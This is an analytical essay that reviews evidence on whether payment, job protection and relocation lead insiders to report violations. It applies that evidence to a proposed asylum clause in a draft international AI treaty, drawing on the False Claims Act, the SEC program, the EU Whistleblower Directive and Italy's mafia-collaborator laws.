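# Do protection and rewards make insiders report violations? The evidence, and what it implies for relocating people who report on AI

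## The programs, the question and the problem of measurement

Whistleblower programs are laws and offices that encourage insiders to report violations. Insiders are people who know about a violation through their work or because they belong to the organization that commits it. A tip is a report to an authority, whether or not it proves true. Governments encourage tips by paying for them, by protecting insiders from retaliation (harm done to them for reporting, from dismissal to violence), or by moving them somewhere safe, often with their families and sometimes under a new name. Payment and job protection are common, but governments rarely relocate people, and those they do relocate are mostly witnesses against organized crime.

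Several groups have recently proposed international agreements to limit or halt the development of the most capable AI systems, and some of the proposals promise refuge to people who expose cheating. *Article X* of a draft treaty, published alongside the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would oblige the parties to give these people and their families asylum or humanitarian protection, issue them travel documents and coordinate their transit. The question is whether a credible offer of this kind would lead people who know of hidden breaches to report them. No such treaty is in force, so any answer has to draw on programs that governments built for other violations: fraud against the US government, securities fraud, breaches of EU law and mafia crime.

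### What an insider might know

The draft article covers concealed chips, undeclared datacenters, prohibited training or research, and false declarations. In an undeclared training run, for example, a company or state agency trains a larger model than the agreement allows, in a building it has not declared to the verification body, which checks whether parties keep the agreement. From outside, inspectors would look for the building and its power use. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) worked out the size at which these methods stop working, measured in H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. A site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, and its cooling equipment stands out in satellite images. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and at 100, the whole facility fits in a 12-meter container.

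Those figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be hard to hide. They also estimate that on the order of a million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips are unaccounted for. The 10,000 threshold comes from a single open-source analysis, and intelligence agencies may well do better.

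Banned research is even harder to find. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. He lists ways to uncover covert projects in rough order of priority, with whistleblowers first, and suggests incentives that include asylum for whistleblowers and their families.

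*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists the people who would know about a violation: the engineers who do the work, the officials who order it and, for an undeclared site, the construction crews, security guards, chip and energy suppliers, and finance staff. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) adds local residents who notice something odd. The published credits for OpenAI's GPT-4 name 287 contributors, and those for Google's first Gemini models name 1,254.

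However, smaller sites also employ fewer people, so the sites that are hardest to detect from outside tend to have the fewest potential reporters. A careful violator could restrict the project to a few vetted and closely watched staff, and AI systems may take over much of the research. Baker and colleagues therefore say it is unclear how effective whistleblower programs would be, since that depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they stay. Scher and colleagues are more hopeful in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They argue that states would probably sign such an agreement only amid widespread alarm about AI, and that some insiders would then probably speak up. That is a reasonable guess about motives, but it doesn't show whether an alarmed engineer would report a violation while under surveillance and with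 a family in the same country.

The offer also has to reach that engineer. A state that controls the network and the cameras can block or alter a message, so Baker and colleagues propose that employers routinely send relevant staff to a building that the verifying side secures. They mention asylum or refugee status as possible incentives, but doubt that any incentive would reliably overcome a determined effort to compartmentalize the work and choose staff for their loyalty.

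### Four existing programs

The False Claims Act, a US law dating from the Civil War, prohibits defrauding the federal government. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Qui Tam* (2021), it allows a private person, called a relator, to sue in the government's name and keep a share of the recovery. Relators need not be victims of the fraud. They must notify the government, which has 60 days to decide whether to take over the case. If it does, a successful relator ordinarily receives 15 to 25 percent of the proceeds; a relator who carries on alone and wins receives 25 to 30 percent. The share is at most 10 percent when the case rests mainly on public information. A court may reduce the share of a relator who planned and initiated the fraud, and a relator convicted of a crime for a role in it gets nothing. Relators are paid only if there is a judgment or a settlement, but they are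 protected against retaliation even if they lose or never file a suit. An employer who retaliates owes double back pay with interest, plus damages.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, runs a program that Congress created in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. People send tips to the agency, which handles the legal action. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the information must be original, volunteered before the authorities ask for it, and lead to a successful action with sanctions above $1 million. The award is then 10 to 30 percent of the money collected. In one 2025 case, a person's help substantially advanced an investigation and saved the staff considerable time, but the SEC paid no award because it had collected no money by the time of its final order. The agency lowers awards for people who delayed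 unreasonably or took part in the misconduct. Dodd-Frank also prohibits employers from retaliating, and *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) recommends copying this rule for AI.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), known as the Whistleblower Directive, requires member states to protect whistleblowers but not to pay them. It gave member states until December 2021 to pass laws shielding people who report breaches of EU law they learned of through their work. Whistleblowers may use a channel inside the organization or go to a national authority. They are protected if they reasonably believed the information was true, even if it turns out to be wrong or no fine follows. Member states may treat whistleblowers more generously than the directive requires.

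Italy's 1991 measures deal with a very different sort of reporter. *Accomplice-Witness and Organized Crime* (Acconcia, Immordino and colleagues, 2013) describes two decrees. The January decree protects people who are in danger because of information they gave the judicial authorities. The May decree offers mafia members full or partial amnesty for information that leads to further prosecutions or exposes the officials who help the mafia. The state often adds a stable wage, health insurance and housing. Protection can include a move to a secret address and, in the gravest cases, a new identity. Former members who testify on these terms are called collaborators of justice. Italy also protects innocent people who testify about organized crime, known as witnesses of justice, but the program's main users have been criminals, who rarely came forward before they were under investigation.

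| Program | Payment | Job protection | Relocation | Leniency | Typical reporter guilty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False Claims Act | 15–30% of recoveries | Yes | No | No | No |
| SEC program | 10–30% of sanctions collected, if sanctions exceed $1 million | Yes | No | No | No |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | None required | Yes | No | No | No |
| Italy's 1991 measures | Living support | Not the aim | Yes | Yes | Yes |

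Only the Italian program provides evidence on relocation, and it combines relocation with leniency. A mafia member facing a life sentence gains a great deal from leniency even if he does not want to move. An engineer who has broken no law has no sentence to reduce, and would consider relocation purely as protection. But an AI agreement could turn some insiders into offenders. Scher expects that penalties for banned research could include prison, in which case the staff of a covert project would need leniency as well as relocation. Even among the 30 well-known whistleblowers whom Beri and Baker studied, between 20 and 33 percent were complicit in what they reported.

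The two American programs have a different limitation as models, which is that both pay a percentage of the money the violator hands over. A company might pay a large fine for an undeclared training run, but a government running a secret project probably would not, so an award for exposing such a project would need another source of funds.

### Why reporting is hard to measure

Nobody has a count of undetected violations, so nobody knows what share of all violations insiders report. This makes the number of tips a poor guide to whether a program works. Suppose that 100 firms break a rule each year and insiders report 10 of them. A new award raises the reporting rate from 10 to 20 percent and deters half of the violators. Insiders now report 20 percent of 50 violations, so the number of tips is still 10 even though violations have halved. A rise in tips is just as ambiguous, since it could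 come from greater willingness to report or from more violations.

Acconcia and colleagues face the same difficulty with prosecutions, because a policy that deters every crime can produce the same figures as one that detects none. They get around this by studying mafia murders, since the police learn of nearly all murders whether or not anyone talks. An AI agreement has no obvious equivalent, because a concealed training run may never be discovered.

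The quality of tips, meaning how often they are true, new and usable, also varies. Two people sent about 12,000 of the roughly 27,000 tips that the SEC received in fiscal 2025, so the raw total is a poor measure of how many insiders came forward. Researchers therefore use proxies such as investigations opened, cases settled or awards paid, but these depend on the authority as much as on the reporter. If an agency hires more investigators, more tips will end in a settlement, even if the tips are no better than before. In Europe the basic figures may not exist, because the directive calls for yearly counts of reports and resulting investigations from member states only where these are available centrally.

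Case studies can show why people reported, but they have trouble showing how those people differed from others who stayed silent. Beri and Baker drew their 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. At least 87 percent appeared to have a moral motive, and 57 to 67 percent suffered retaliation. But all 30 had succeeded in getting their information out. Without a matching group of people who knew of a violation and kept quiet, we cannot tell whether the silent colleagues had weaker morals, more to lose or no one to call. Beri and Baker acknowledge the problem and tried to gather information about colleagues who stayed silent, but it was too sparse to publish.

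Reforms are also often introduced together, which makes their separate effects hard to measure. In 1986 Congress raised the maximum relator's share under the False Claims Act from 25 to 30 percent, but it also raised damages from double to triple, gave employees a right to sue over retaliation, and made fraud easier to prove. If more relators came forward afterwards, it would be hard to tell which change brought them. Italy presents the same problem, since it introduced leniency and protection within months of each other, along with harsher punishment for mafia members. Acconcia and colleagues also raise the possibility that prosecutors pushed for the law just when rivalries inside the mafia had left many members ready to defect, in which case some of them might have talked anyway.

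### Difference-in-differences

Difference-in-differences is economists' standard tool for separating a program's effect from everything else going on at the time. It compares the change in a group affected by a new rule with the change in a similar group that is not affected.

Imagine a country that introduces awards for tips about fraud in hospital billing and leaves the rules for construction fraud alone. In the year before the awards, the authorities receive 40 tips about hospitals and 30 about construction. In the year after, they receive 70 and 45. A simple before-and-after comparison credits the awards with 30 extra hospital tips. But construction tips rose by 15 without any award, perhaps because a national scandal put fraud in the news. Subtracting that rise gives the estimate:

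(70 − 40) − (45 − 30) = 15

The subtraction is valid only if hospital tips would also have risen by 15 without the award. Economists call this assumption parallel trends. They can check whether the two groups moved together in earlier years, but they can never observe what hospital tips would have done without the award. The estimate also depends on whether "moving together" means rising by the same number or by the same percentage. Construction tips grew by half. If hospital tips had also grown by half without the award, they would have reached 60, and the award would account for 10 extra tips, not 15. If publicity about the award encouraged construction workers to report as well, the method understates the effect. The method also does not measure how many violations occurred, so some of the extra tips may reflect a rise in hospital fraud.

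Italian law allows a natural comparison of this type. The 1991 leniency was available to members of mafia-type associations but not to members of ordinary criminal associations, which often do similar things. Acconcia and colleagues compare prosecutions for the two offenses. Their national figures start in 1988, but their provincial figures start only in 1993, two years after the law. They can therefore see whether the two kinds of prosecution diverged across provinces once the program was running, but they cannot measure the provincial change from before the law to after it. They also concede that the state may have shifted resources toward fighting the mafia at about the same time, which would have increased mafia prosecutions with or without collaborators.

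## What economic theory predicts about reporting

Economists usually treat reporting as a choice in which a person weighs what a report would bring against what it would cost. In a simple version, an insider reports if

p × A + M > L + C

Here A is the award and p is the chance of receiving it. M is the moral value of reporting, meaning how much the insider would give up to see the violation exposed. L is the expected loss from retaliation that remains after protection. C is the burden of the protection itself.

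This is a simplification, because it adds conscience, money and fear together although payment may weaken the moral motive. But most of its terms also appear in more careful models. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Of Snitches and Riches* (2017) describes one that includes ostracism, poorer job prospects and damage to health, as well as the chance that a report earns nothing because the agency finds it unconvincing or has too many cases. The harm to a career can last, and a court can't easily undo it by ordering back pay. VoxDev cites research by Adams-Prassl and colleagues, who found that people who report violence by a co-worker suffer large falls in employment and earnings for at least five years.

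### What relocation changes

Relocation lowers L and raises C. An employer or government will find it hard to punish someone who lives abroad under a new name, but that person has left behind their home, career and relatives. A researcher with a new name also loses the publications and contacts that made them employable.

Whether relocation is worthwhile depends on how bad the retaliation would be. Take two engineers for whom the expected award and the moral value of reporting add up to 100. One works for a company and would probably lose her job, a loss of 60. The other works on a secret state project and risks prison, a loss of 300. Relocation would reduce either loss to 20, but moving would itself be a loss of 70, for a total of 90. The company engineer would report either way and would rather stay, while the state engineer would report only if he could leave. If his parents had to stay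 behind and the state could punish them, his remaining loss might be 150 instead of 20, and he would keep quiet.

Under this rule, an offer that insiders are free to refuse cannot discourage any of them from reporting. But an insider who doubts the offer will count only part of the reduction in L that it promises. Insiders have reason to doubt it, because a report can't be taken back, and once the authority has the information, it has less incentive to spend money on the person who supplied it.

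### The boss, the member and the legislator

Acconcia and colleagues built a formal model of the Italian approach, with a boss who plans a crime, a member who carries it out, and a legislator who wants to minimize crime. Events unfold in this order:

1. The legislator commits to forgiving a certain share of the sentence of any member who testifies.
2. The boss learns how much the crime would earn. If he goes ahead, he offers the member a wage just high enough for him to accept.
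3. The authorities may open an investigation. Some officials are honest and others protect the organization, and the member does not know which kind he faces.
4. The member discovers how much he dreads a trial, and decides whether to testify against the boss.

Dread of a trial stands in for internal loyalty. In a close-knit organization members dread it little, and in a divided one they dread it a lot. Call this dread T, the sentence S, the chance of conviction if the member stays silent q, and the forgiven share f. Silence costs him q × S + T. Testimony costs him whatever remains of the sentence, (1 − f) × S, plus the retaliation loss L. So he talks if

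T > (1 − f − q) × S + L

Suppose the sentence is 10 years, the chance of conviction is 40 percent, and retaliation would be as bad as 8 years in prison. Even with a full amnesty (f = 1), the right-hand side is 4, so only members who dread the trial more than they would dread 4 years in prison will talk. If protection cuts the harm from retaliation to the equivalent of 3 years, the right-hand side falls below zero and every member will talk.

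Leniency has two opposite effects on crime. It encourages members of a criminal organization to testify, which makes their boss more likely to go to prison and the crime less attractive to him. But the boss also has to pay members for the risk of punishment, and members who know they can avoid prison by testifying will work for less. Acconcia and colleagues call these the bright and dark sides of leniency.

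In the model, some leniency always reduces crime. When nobody is talking, a slightly larger amnesty persuades the most frightened members to talk and barely affects wages. As the amnesty grows, more and more of it goes to members who would have talked anyway, and further increases mainly make recruitment cheaper. The best amnesty is the one at which these two effects balance.

Sometimes the best policy goes beyond a full amnesty and pays the member as well. If dread of a trial is spread evenly across members, this happens when

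L + V > q × S + Tmax

where V is the extra punishment the boss can expect if the member testifies, and Tmax is the greatest dread any member might feel. Payment therefore makes sense when retaliation is violent, when testimony is reliable enough to convict the boss, and when the organization is so cohesive that even its most reluctant defendant does not mind a trial much. Poor odds of conviction have the same effect, since silence is then cheap.

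In the example, let V be 5 years and let dread range from 0 to 6. With a retaliation loss of 8, the best policy is to forgive the whole sentence and add a reward worth three years. With a loss of 3, forgiving 80 percent is enough. In both cases five out of six members would talk. Better protection can therefore replace some of the payment here, because the state gets the same testimony while offering members less.

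That result assumes that better protection only lowers L. The model leaves out what a member loses by moving away from home, which matters a great deal for relocation. If relocation removes 5 years' worth of retaliation but the member loses 4 years' worth of family and career, the state still has to add a reward worth 2 years to the full amnesty.

The model also fits an innocent engineer badly, since she has no prison sentence to be forgiven. Acconcia and colleagues assume that members talk only after an investigation has begun, when staying silent is already risky. But the most valuable reports about a hidden AI project would be the ones that start the investigation, and until it starts, an insider who stays silent faces nothing worse than a bad conscience.

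Real projects have more than one member. When Acconcia and colleagues extend their model to two, they find that each is more willing to talk because he fears the other will talk first, so the state can offer less. If prosecutors need both testimonies to convict the boss, though, the state has to offer more. Pei and Strulovici (2019), in *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility*, find that victims' reports of abuse carry little information when the punishment is very heavy. An abuser then avoids abusing several people at once, so a victim has less reason to expect others to back up the accusation. Colleagues on a covert training run would be in a better position, since they would all have seen the same violation.

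### Who else would take the offer

For people who would like to move abroad anyway, C is negative, and asylum is a reward even if they have no violation to report. A relocation program would therefore appeal both to honest insiders with few ties at home and to people willing to invent a story.

Givati (2016), in *A theory of whistleblower rewards*, studied how the risk of false reports should affect payment. Rewards should rise with the harm people suffer for reporting, but only up to a point, as Bigus and Momsen explain in *Whistleblowing*. Larger rewards attract more false accusations, so once that harm is large enough relative to the damage from the violation, the best reward drops to zero. This matters for AI because the proposed agreements assume that a breach could be catastrophic. If so, it may be worth rewarding even people who would suffer greatly for reporting, provided that the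 authority can check what they say.

Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo, in *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*, conclude that severe retaliation calls for larger rewards and tougher penalties for false reports, and that such programs do not work where courts are imprecise. A verification body could hardly prosecute someone for a false report after smuggling them out of a hostile country, but it could ask for evidence that an inspector can test, such as a location or a power contract, before promising relocation. This would filter out some false reports but also exclude honest insiders who can't safely collect evidence.

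Unsubstantiated reports are common even without an offer of asylum. Bigus and Momsen cite a study by Kuang, Lee and Qin in which 237 of 770 external reports of financial misconduct at US listed companies between 2004 and 2014 were substantiated. Many of the other 533 may have been honest mistakes, or true but impossible to prove.

One advantage of relocation over a percentage award is that it gives insiders less reason to delay reporting. Bigus and Momsen discuss an argument by Depoorter and de Mot that an insider who will receive a share of the penalty may wait while the fraud grows, because the penalty grows with it. The value of a new home doesn't depend on how long an illegal training run has lasted.

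### When managers expect reports

Besides threatening employees, managers can control what they know. Nan and Zheng modeled this in "Whistleblowing and Internal Communication", which the McCombs School of Business summarizes in *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire*. In their model, a manager who discovers a defect, such as a safety flaw, decides whether to tell an employee, who can then either fix it or report it to the authorities.

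With moderate rewards, a manager tells an employee about a problem because the employee will often fix it. As rewards grow, the employee becomes more likely to report the problem instead. Above some level of reward, the manager prefers to say nothing. The employee then has nothing to report, so whistleblowing falls and the problem remains.

This is a formal model, which Nan and Zheng did not test on company data. Zheng points to Theranos, the blood-testing startup whose founder tightly controlled what staff knew about its faulty devices. The case shows that a company can hide problems by keeping employees ignorant of them, but it is not evidence that large awards cause companies to do so.

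Rewards have similar distorting effects in related models. In Nan's *Whistleblowing and Information System Design*, a manager may deliberately choose an inaccurate system for detecting defects when rewards are large. In a model by Iwasaki (2025), as rewards for reporting to outsiders rise, employees at first become more likely to report inside the firm, but internal reporting then falls to zero.

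However, in the model in *Leaks, disclosures and internal communication* (Banerjee, Hu and Kim, 2024), stronger incentives for whistleblowers reduce misconduct itself. The manager diverts less of the company's cash as these incentives get stronger, although he also misleads his employee more, which can reduce the firm's value.

The difference comes from the kind of violation. In Nan and Zheng's model, the manager finds a defect he did not choose and wants help with it, while in Banerjee and colleagues' model he decides whether to misbehave. A secret training run is much closer to deliberate misconduct. No junior engineer will quietly fix it, and the people in charge would want secrecy whether or not anyone offered asylum. The offer could still lead them to limit more strictly who knows what, but keeping engineers ignorant of what they are building also slows the work. Nan and Zheng's warning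 applies better to accidental breaches, such as an error in a chip inventory, which a company might correct if its staff could discuss it freely.

### What an inspection gives away

To retaliate, a violator has to know or guess who reported. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019), in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, analyze a game between an authority, a possible violator and an insider who sees what the violator does. If the authority inspects only after a report, the violator can infer from an inspection that the insider reported. The violator can therefore threaten in advance to punish the insider after any inspection. If the threat works, the violator never has to carry it out, because the insider doesn't report and no inspection follows. Acting on every report may therefore stop insiders from reporting.

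Chassang and Padró i Miquel propose making the authority's response less informative by having it sometimes inspect without a report and sometimes do nothing after receiving one. Suppose that the violator retaliates against the insider after every inspection, that retaliation does her 100 units of harm, and that reporting is worth 60 units to her. If the authority inspects after every report and never otherwise, reporting raises her expected loss from 0 to 100, so she stays silent. Now suppose the authority inspects after 80 percent of reports and in 30 percent of cases without one. Her expected loss is 30 if she stays silent and 80 if she reports. Reporting adds only 50, less than the 60 it is worth to her, so she reports. The violator also has to punish people who never reported, which makes his threat harder to maintain. The drawback is that the authority ignores a fifth of the reports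 it receives and inspects some innocent people.

Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, tried a version of this at a large garment manufacturer in Bangladesh. In phone surveys about harassment, they automatically recorded a random subset of answers as complaints, so that no recorded complaint proved the worker had made one. Reports of physical harassment rose by 290 percent from 1.5 percent, and reports of sexual harassment by 271 percent from 1.8 percent. Leaving the worker's team out of the record had no significant effect. In laboratory tests, described in *Secure Survey Design in Organizations*, Chassang and Zehnder also found that deliberately distorted records worked better than direct questions. These studies are good evidence that deniability matters to frightened people, though answering a survey is a much smaller step than exposing a state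 secret.

An AI agreement could easily include random inspections of declared datacenters, which would make an inspection prompted by a tip look routine. Tips about undeclared sites are harder to conceal. If inspectors arrive at an anonymous warehouse, someone has almost certainly tipped them off, unless they also search many ordinary warehouses or can point to satellite images or power records. This makes it hardest to hide the identity of people who report undeclared sites, whose information is also the hardest to replace.

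Relocation also conflicts with deniability. An engineer who disappears with his family a week before an inspection has identified himself as the source, and any relatives or friends who stayed behind may be punished. He might do better to report secretly, remain in his job and leave only if suspicion falls on him. That would keep the information coming, but it is risky because a government that suspects its staff can take away their passports before they can leave.

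### Predictions that the evidence can test

- Larger awards should bring in more tips, at least up to some level. If tips then fall while violations continue, that would support Nan and Zheng. If both fall, deterrence is the better explanation.
- More generous programs should attract more false or unusable tips, unless the authority can check them cheaply and penalize deliberate lies.
- Legal protection against dismissal should encourage people whose main fear is losing their job. It should do little for those who fear blacklisting, prison or violence.
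- In Italy, leniency and protection together should lead to the conviction of more bosses, as well as more ordinary members. Fewer members should collaborate where courts often acquit, and fewest of all in organizations built on family ties.
- Relocation should appeal mainly to people who face prison or violence and can bring their families, or who have little to leave behind. Most people who risk only their jobs should turn it down.

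## Paying for lawsuits: evidence from the False Claims Act

The False Claims Act offers an unusually good test of whether larger awards bring in more reports, and whether those reports have merit. Authorities usually keep tips secret, but a qui tam suit normally becomes public once the judge unseals it. Researchers can therefore count the suits, see which ones the government joined, and find out what happened to the people who filed them.

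Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, did all of this for 5,138 suits filed between 1994 and 2012.

### Three rulings that made suits more valuable

The Act applies throughout the United States, so there is no untouched group of states to compare with the rest. But the country's 94 federal district courts belong to 12 circuits, and each circuit has a court of appeals whose rulings bind the districts below it. Dey and colleagues used three rulings that raised the likely payment in some circuits and left the others alone:

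- In 1994 the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, ruled that the government could influence a settlement only if it had joined the suit. Relators could then offer a company a broad release from liability in return for a larger payment.
- In 2002 the Eighth Circuit, in the Midwest, ruled that damages could exceed the amount alleged in the original complaint.
- In 2007 the Seventh Circuit, which includes Illinois, allowed penalties far larger than the damages.

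Larger recoveries mean larger awards, and settlements in the affected districts grew after the rulings. Dey and colleagues then used difference-in-differences to compare these districts with the rest.

| Outcome | Average per district and year | Change after a ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Suits filed | 2.88 | +6.9% |
| Length of the government's investigation | 409 days | +36.5% |
| Share of suits the government joined | 18.0% | +3.2 percentage points |
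| Share of suits settled | 18.5% | +3.0 percentage points |

Dey and colleagues report the last two changes as "3.2%" and "3%", but their tables show that these are percentage points. The share of suits settled rose from about 18.5 to 21.5 percent, a relative increase of about a sixth.

The increase in the number of suits is small and uncertain, at one extra suit every four or five years in an average district. In the main analysis it is significant only at the 10 percent level, a weak standard, although an alternative method gives a larger and somewhat more certain increase of 10.7 percent. The Ninth Circuit's ruling came in the first year of the data, so there is almost no earlier period to compare with. The evidence from that circuit comes mostly from changes after 2001, when the same court opened the way for judges to reject triple damages as excessive.

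Relators can often choose among several courts, so a ruling might just move suits from one circuit to another. Dey and colleagues looked for a drop in filings in other circuits and found none.

*Privatizing Plaintiffs* (Nguyen and Perez, 2018) found that stronger state incentives increased neither the number of Medicaid suits nor the number of baseless ones between 2004 and 2016. The federal government and the states jointly fund Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes, so in a state without its own false claims law, relators collect a share of the federal money only. If the federal government pays half the cost of Medicaid in that state, a relator with a 20 percent share gets 10 percent of the total recovery. A state law with its own award provision doubles this to 20 percent. Nguyen and Perez conclude that potential relators are limited by their ability to find and pursue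 a case.

Both studies suggest that when a program already pays a substantial share, paying more brings in few extra reporters, so they disagree less than they seem to. We can't tell from either study how many people would sue if there were no award.

### Did the money buy meritless suits?

Critics of awards argue that money attracts people with grudges or weak evidence, who waste investigators' time. They have some support, since fewer than 30 percent of the suits ended in a settlement. In an earlier draft of the study, Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos (2019) saw this as a reason to worry that the program triggers many meritless allegations.

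But a low success rate doesn't show whether larger awards lower it. Suppose 100 suits would have been filed without a ruling, and 18.5 percent of them would have settled. If larger awards had attracted seven more suits, all worthless, the settlement rate would have fallen to 17.3 percent. The actual rate rose to about 21.5 percent.

Taken literally, that result is implausible. It means 23 settlements from 107 suits, so four or five of the seven extra suits would have had to settle, when fewer than a third of suits normally do. Something else must have raised the settlement rate.

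The rulings may have changed how defendants and the government behaved. Defendants who stood to lose more at trial had more reason to settle. The Ninth Circuit's ruling also gave the government a reason to join more suits, because joining was now the only way to police a settlement. To check for changes in the government's behavior, Dey and colleagues looked at False Claims Act suits that the government had started without a whistleblower. The rulings affected those suits significantly less, so a general change in enforcement probably doesn't explain the results. This check is less informative about whether relators' suits settled because defendants stood to lose more at trial.

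The other possibility is that the results come from how the averages are calculated. The study has one observation for each district in each year, and years without any suits appear to count as zero percent settled and zero days of investigation. If a district that normally gets no suits gets one with an ordinary 30 percent chance of settling, its expected settlement rate rises from 0 to 30 percent, although the suit is no better than average. If this happened in one out of ten observations, the overall rate would rise by 3 points, the increase Dey and colleagues found. Investigations would also appear to get longer.

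The safest conclusion is therefore that the extra suits were about as good as the ones people would have filed anyway. That still counts against the critics, because worthless suits would not have raised the settlement rate, even in districts that had none before. But it doesn't confirm Dey and colleagues' suggestion that larger awards improve the quality of reports.

Settlement is also an imperfect measure of merit. *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?* (Leder-Luis, 2023) points out that a nervous defendant may settle a frivolous case, and a relator may drop a good one because it costs too much. Longer investigations are ambiguous too. Dey and colleagues treat them as a sign that the government had valuable information to pursue, while Nguyen and Perez, who also found that cases grew longer, see them as a drain on resources.

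Larger awards didn't lead more employees to bypass their managers, contrary to what some of the formal models predict. Of the 1,666 employee relators whose court documents Dey and colleagues could read, 54 percent had complained inside the company before suing, and the rulings had no measurable effect on that share. However, the data cover only employees who sued, so they omit those who complained internally and then gave up, and those whose company fixed the problem.

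About 2,500 suits from the period are missing from the data because they were still under seal. Dey and colleagues also did not measure deterrence, so the 6.9 percent increase may understate how much more willing people became to sue.

### What happened to the people who sued

Of the 897 employees who complained internally first, 61 percent said in the court documents that the company ignored the complaint, and 10 percent said it tried to cover up the problem. Only 6 percent mentioned an internal investigation.

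Of these 897 employees, 505 (56 percent) wrote that the company fired them. Another 219 described harassment, 135 threats and 82 a demotion, and some reported more than one. Only 275, or 31 percent, reported no retaliation. Dey and colleagues give lower rates, such as 37 percent for firing, because they divide by the 1,355 answers rather than the 897 people.

The people who gave these accounts were suing their employers, so they had a reason to make the employer's conduct sound as bad as possible. The figures may also overstate retaliation because they leave out sealed suits, and some judges keep a suit sealed because the relator still works for the company. Even so, retaliation was clearly common, despite the Act's penalties for it.

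Dey and colleagues traced the later careers of 89 of the relators through a professional networking site. The relators took 1.1 years on average to start a new job. That job was better than the old one for 31 percent, equivalent for 21 percent and worse for 10 percent, while another 21 percent became self-employed. The remaining profiles did not give enough information. About eight years after the suit, 58 percent had a job at least as good as the one they had lost. People whose careers collapsed may be less likely to keep a public profile, so outcomes for relators as a whole were probably somewhat worse.

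At least 16 percent of the relators took their next job in another state, and 35 percent changed industry. By their latest job, these figures had risen to 24 and 42 percent. We can't tell how many moved or changed industry because of their suit, since location was unknown for about half of the sample and many Americans make such changes anyway. Those who moved kept their own names, so their experience is a poor guide to relocation under a new identity.

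Dey and colleagues compared the incomes of 86 relators with those of 86 coworkers of similar age and position. They had no pay records, so they used the median income of each person's neighborhood. By this measure, relators fell behind their coworkers by 7.3 percent after one year and 8.6 percent over ten years, or about $6,500 a year. This is a crude substitute for salary, because it shows no loss for someone who loses a job but keeps the house and may show a large loss for someone who moves to be near a new employer.

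Relators were also 7.7 percentage points more likely to face a court judgment or a lien (a creditor's legal claim on their property) in the first year, though this gap later shrank to about 2 points. There was no clear increase in bankruptcy, divorce, traffic violations or criminal records. But the study could easily have missed a moderate increase in divorce, because it covered 86 relators and divorce filings are public in only some states. It also had no medical data.

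Interviews give a darker impression. *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies* (Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello, 2010) reports interviews with relators in drug-company cases, 22 of them insiders. According to TAF Coalition's *Importance of Whistleblowers to Reducing Fraud* (2012), six of those insiders reported divorces or other severe strain. All had won their cases, and there was no comparison group, so the interviews show how bad the outcomes can be without establishing how common they are.

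### Ten years of losses against one uncertain award

Dey and colleagues estimate that a relator can expect an award of about $140,000. They multiply the share of suits settled by the average settlement and by the relator's typical share of it:

18.5% × $3.8 million × 20% ≈ $140,000

A loss of $6,500 a year adds up to $65,000 over ten years, so the average relator would come out $75,000 ahead before taxes and lawyers' fees. The award arrives an average of four years after the suit begins, so relators need savings or a new job in the meantime.

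But hardly anyone receives the average. On these figures, out of 1,000 relators, 185 win about $760,000 each and end the decade about $695,000 ahead, while the other 815 win nothing and end it $65,000 behind. Total awards therefore exceed relators' combined losses, even though most relators lose money.

The $140,000 estimate is probably too low. The $3.8 million seems already to include suits and years that produced no money, so multiplying it by the chance of a settlement counts the failures twice. The 5,138 suits produced $18.3 billion, or about $3.6 million for every suit filed, successful or not. An award of a fifth of that would be roughly $700,000 per suit. This average is higher, but most people who file still get no award.

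Awards are very unequal, even among the winners. In Leder-Luis's data on health-care suits, 35.7 percent of suits recovered any money. The median award in those cases was $250,000, but the total paid to relators implies an average of about $3.6 million. So of every 100 people who file a health-care suit, around 64 get nothing, 18 get up to $250,000, and 18 get more, with a few getting far more.

In the simple model of reporting, an insider weighs p × A, the chance of an award times its size. A 1 percent chance of $14 million is then worth the same as a certain $140,000, but most people with a mortgage would prefer the certain sum. A small chance of a very large award may attract a few people willing to take the risk, and their lawyers, but it offers little security to a cautious engineer who expects to lose her job.

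Relocation could avoid this problem if the authority granted it to anyone who brought credible evidence, without waiting for a conviction or a fine. The insider would then know in advance what she would get. But she would also have to leave home, whereas a relator who loses a case can often find an equivalent job nearby.

### Who exposes fraud where awards are available

The rulings show the effect of making a program that already pays more generous. Comparing places that offer awards with places that do not would better show the effect of having awards at all. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) came close to this by comparing industries.

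Dyck and colleagues studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004, reading about 800 news articles per case to find out who first exposed each one. Among the frauds not revealed by the companies' own management, employees exposed 17 percent, more than any other group. The media and industry regulators each exposed 13 percent, auditors about 10 percent and the SEC 7 percent. The researchers attribute this partly to the fact that employees come across fraud in their normal work, while outsiders have to search for it.

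In health care, employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds, compared with 14 percent in all other industries. The government pays many medical bills, so health-care employees are much more likely to qualify for an award under the False Claims Act. The difference remained after Dyck and colleagues controlled for other features of the industries.

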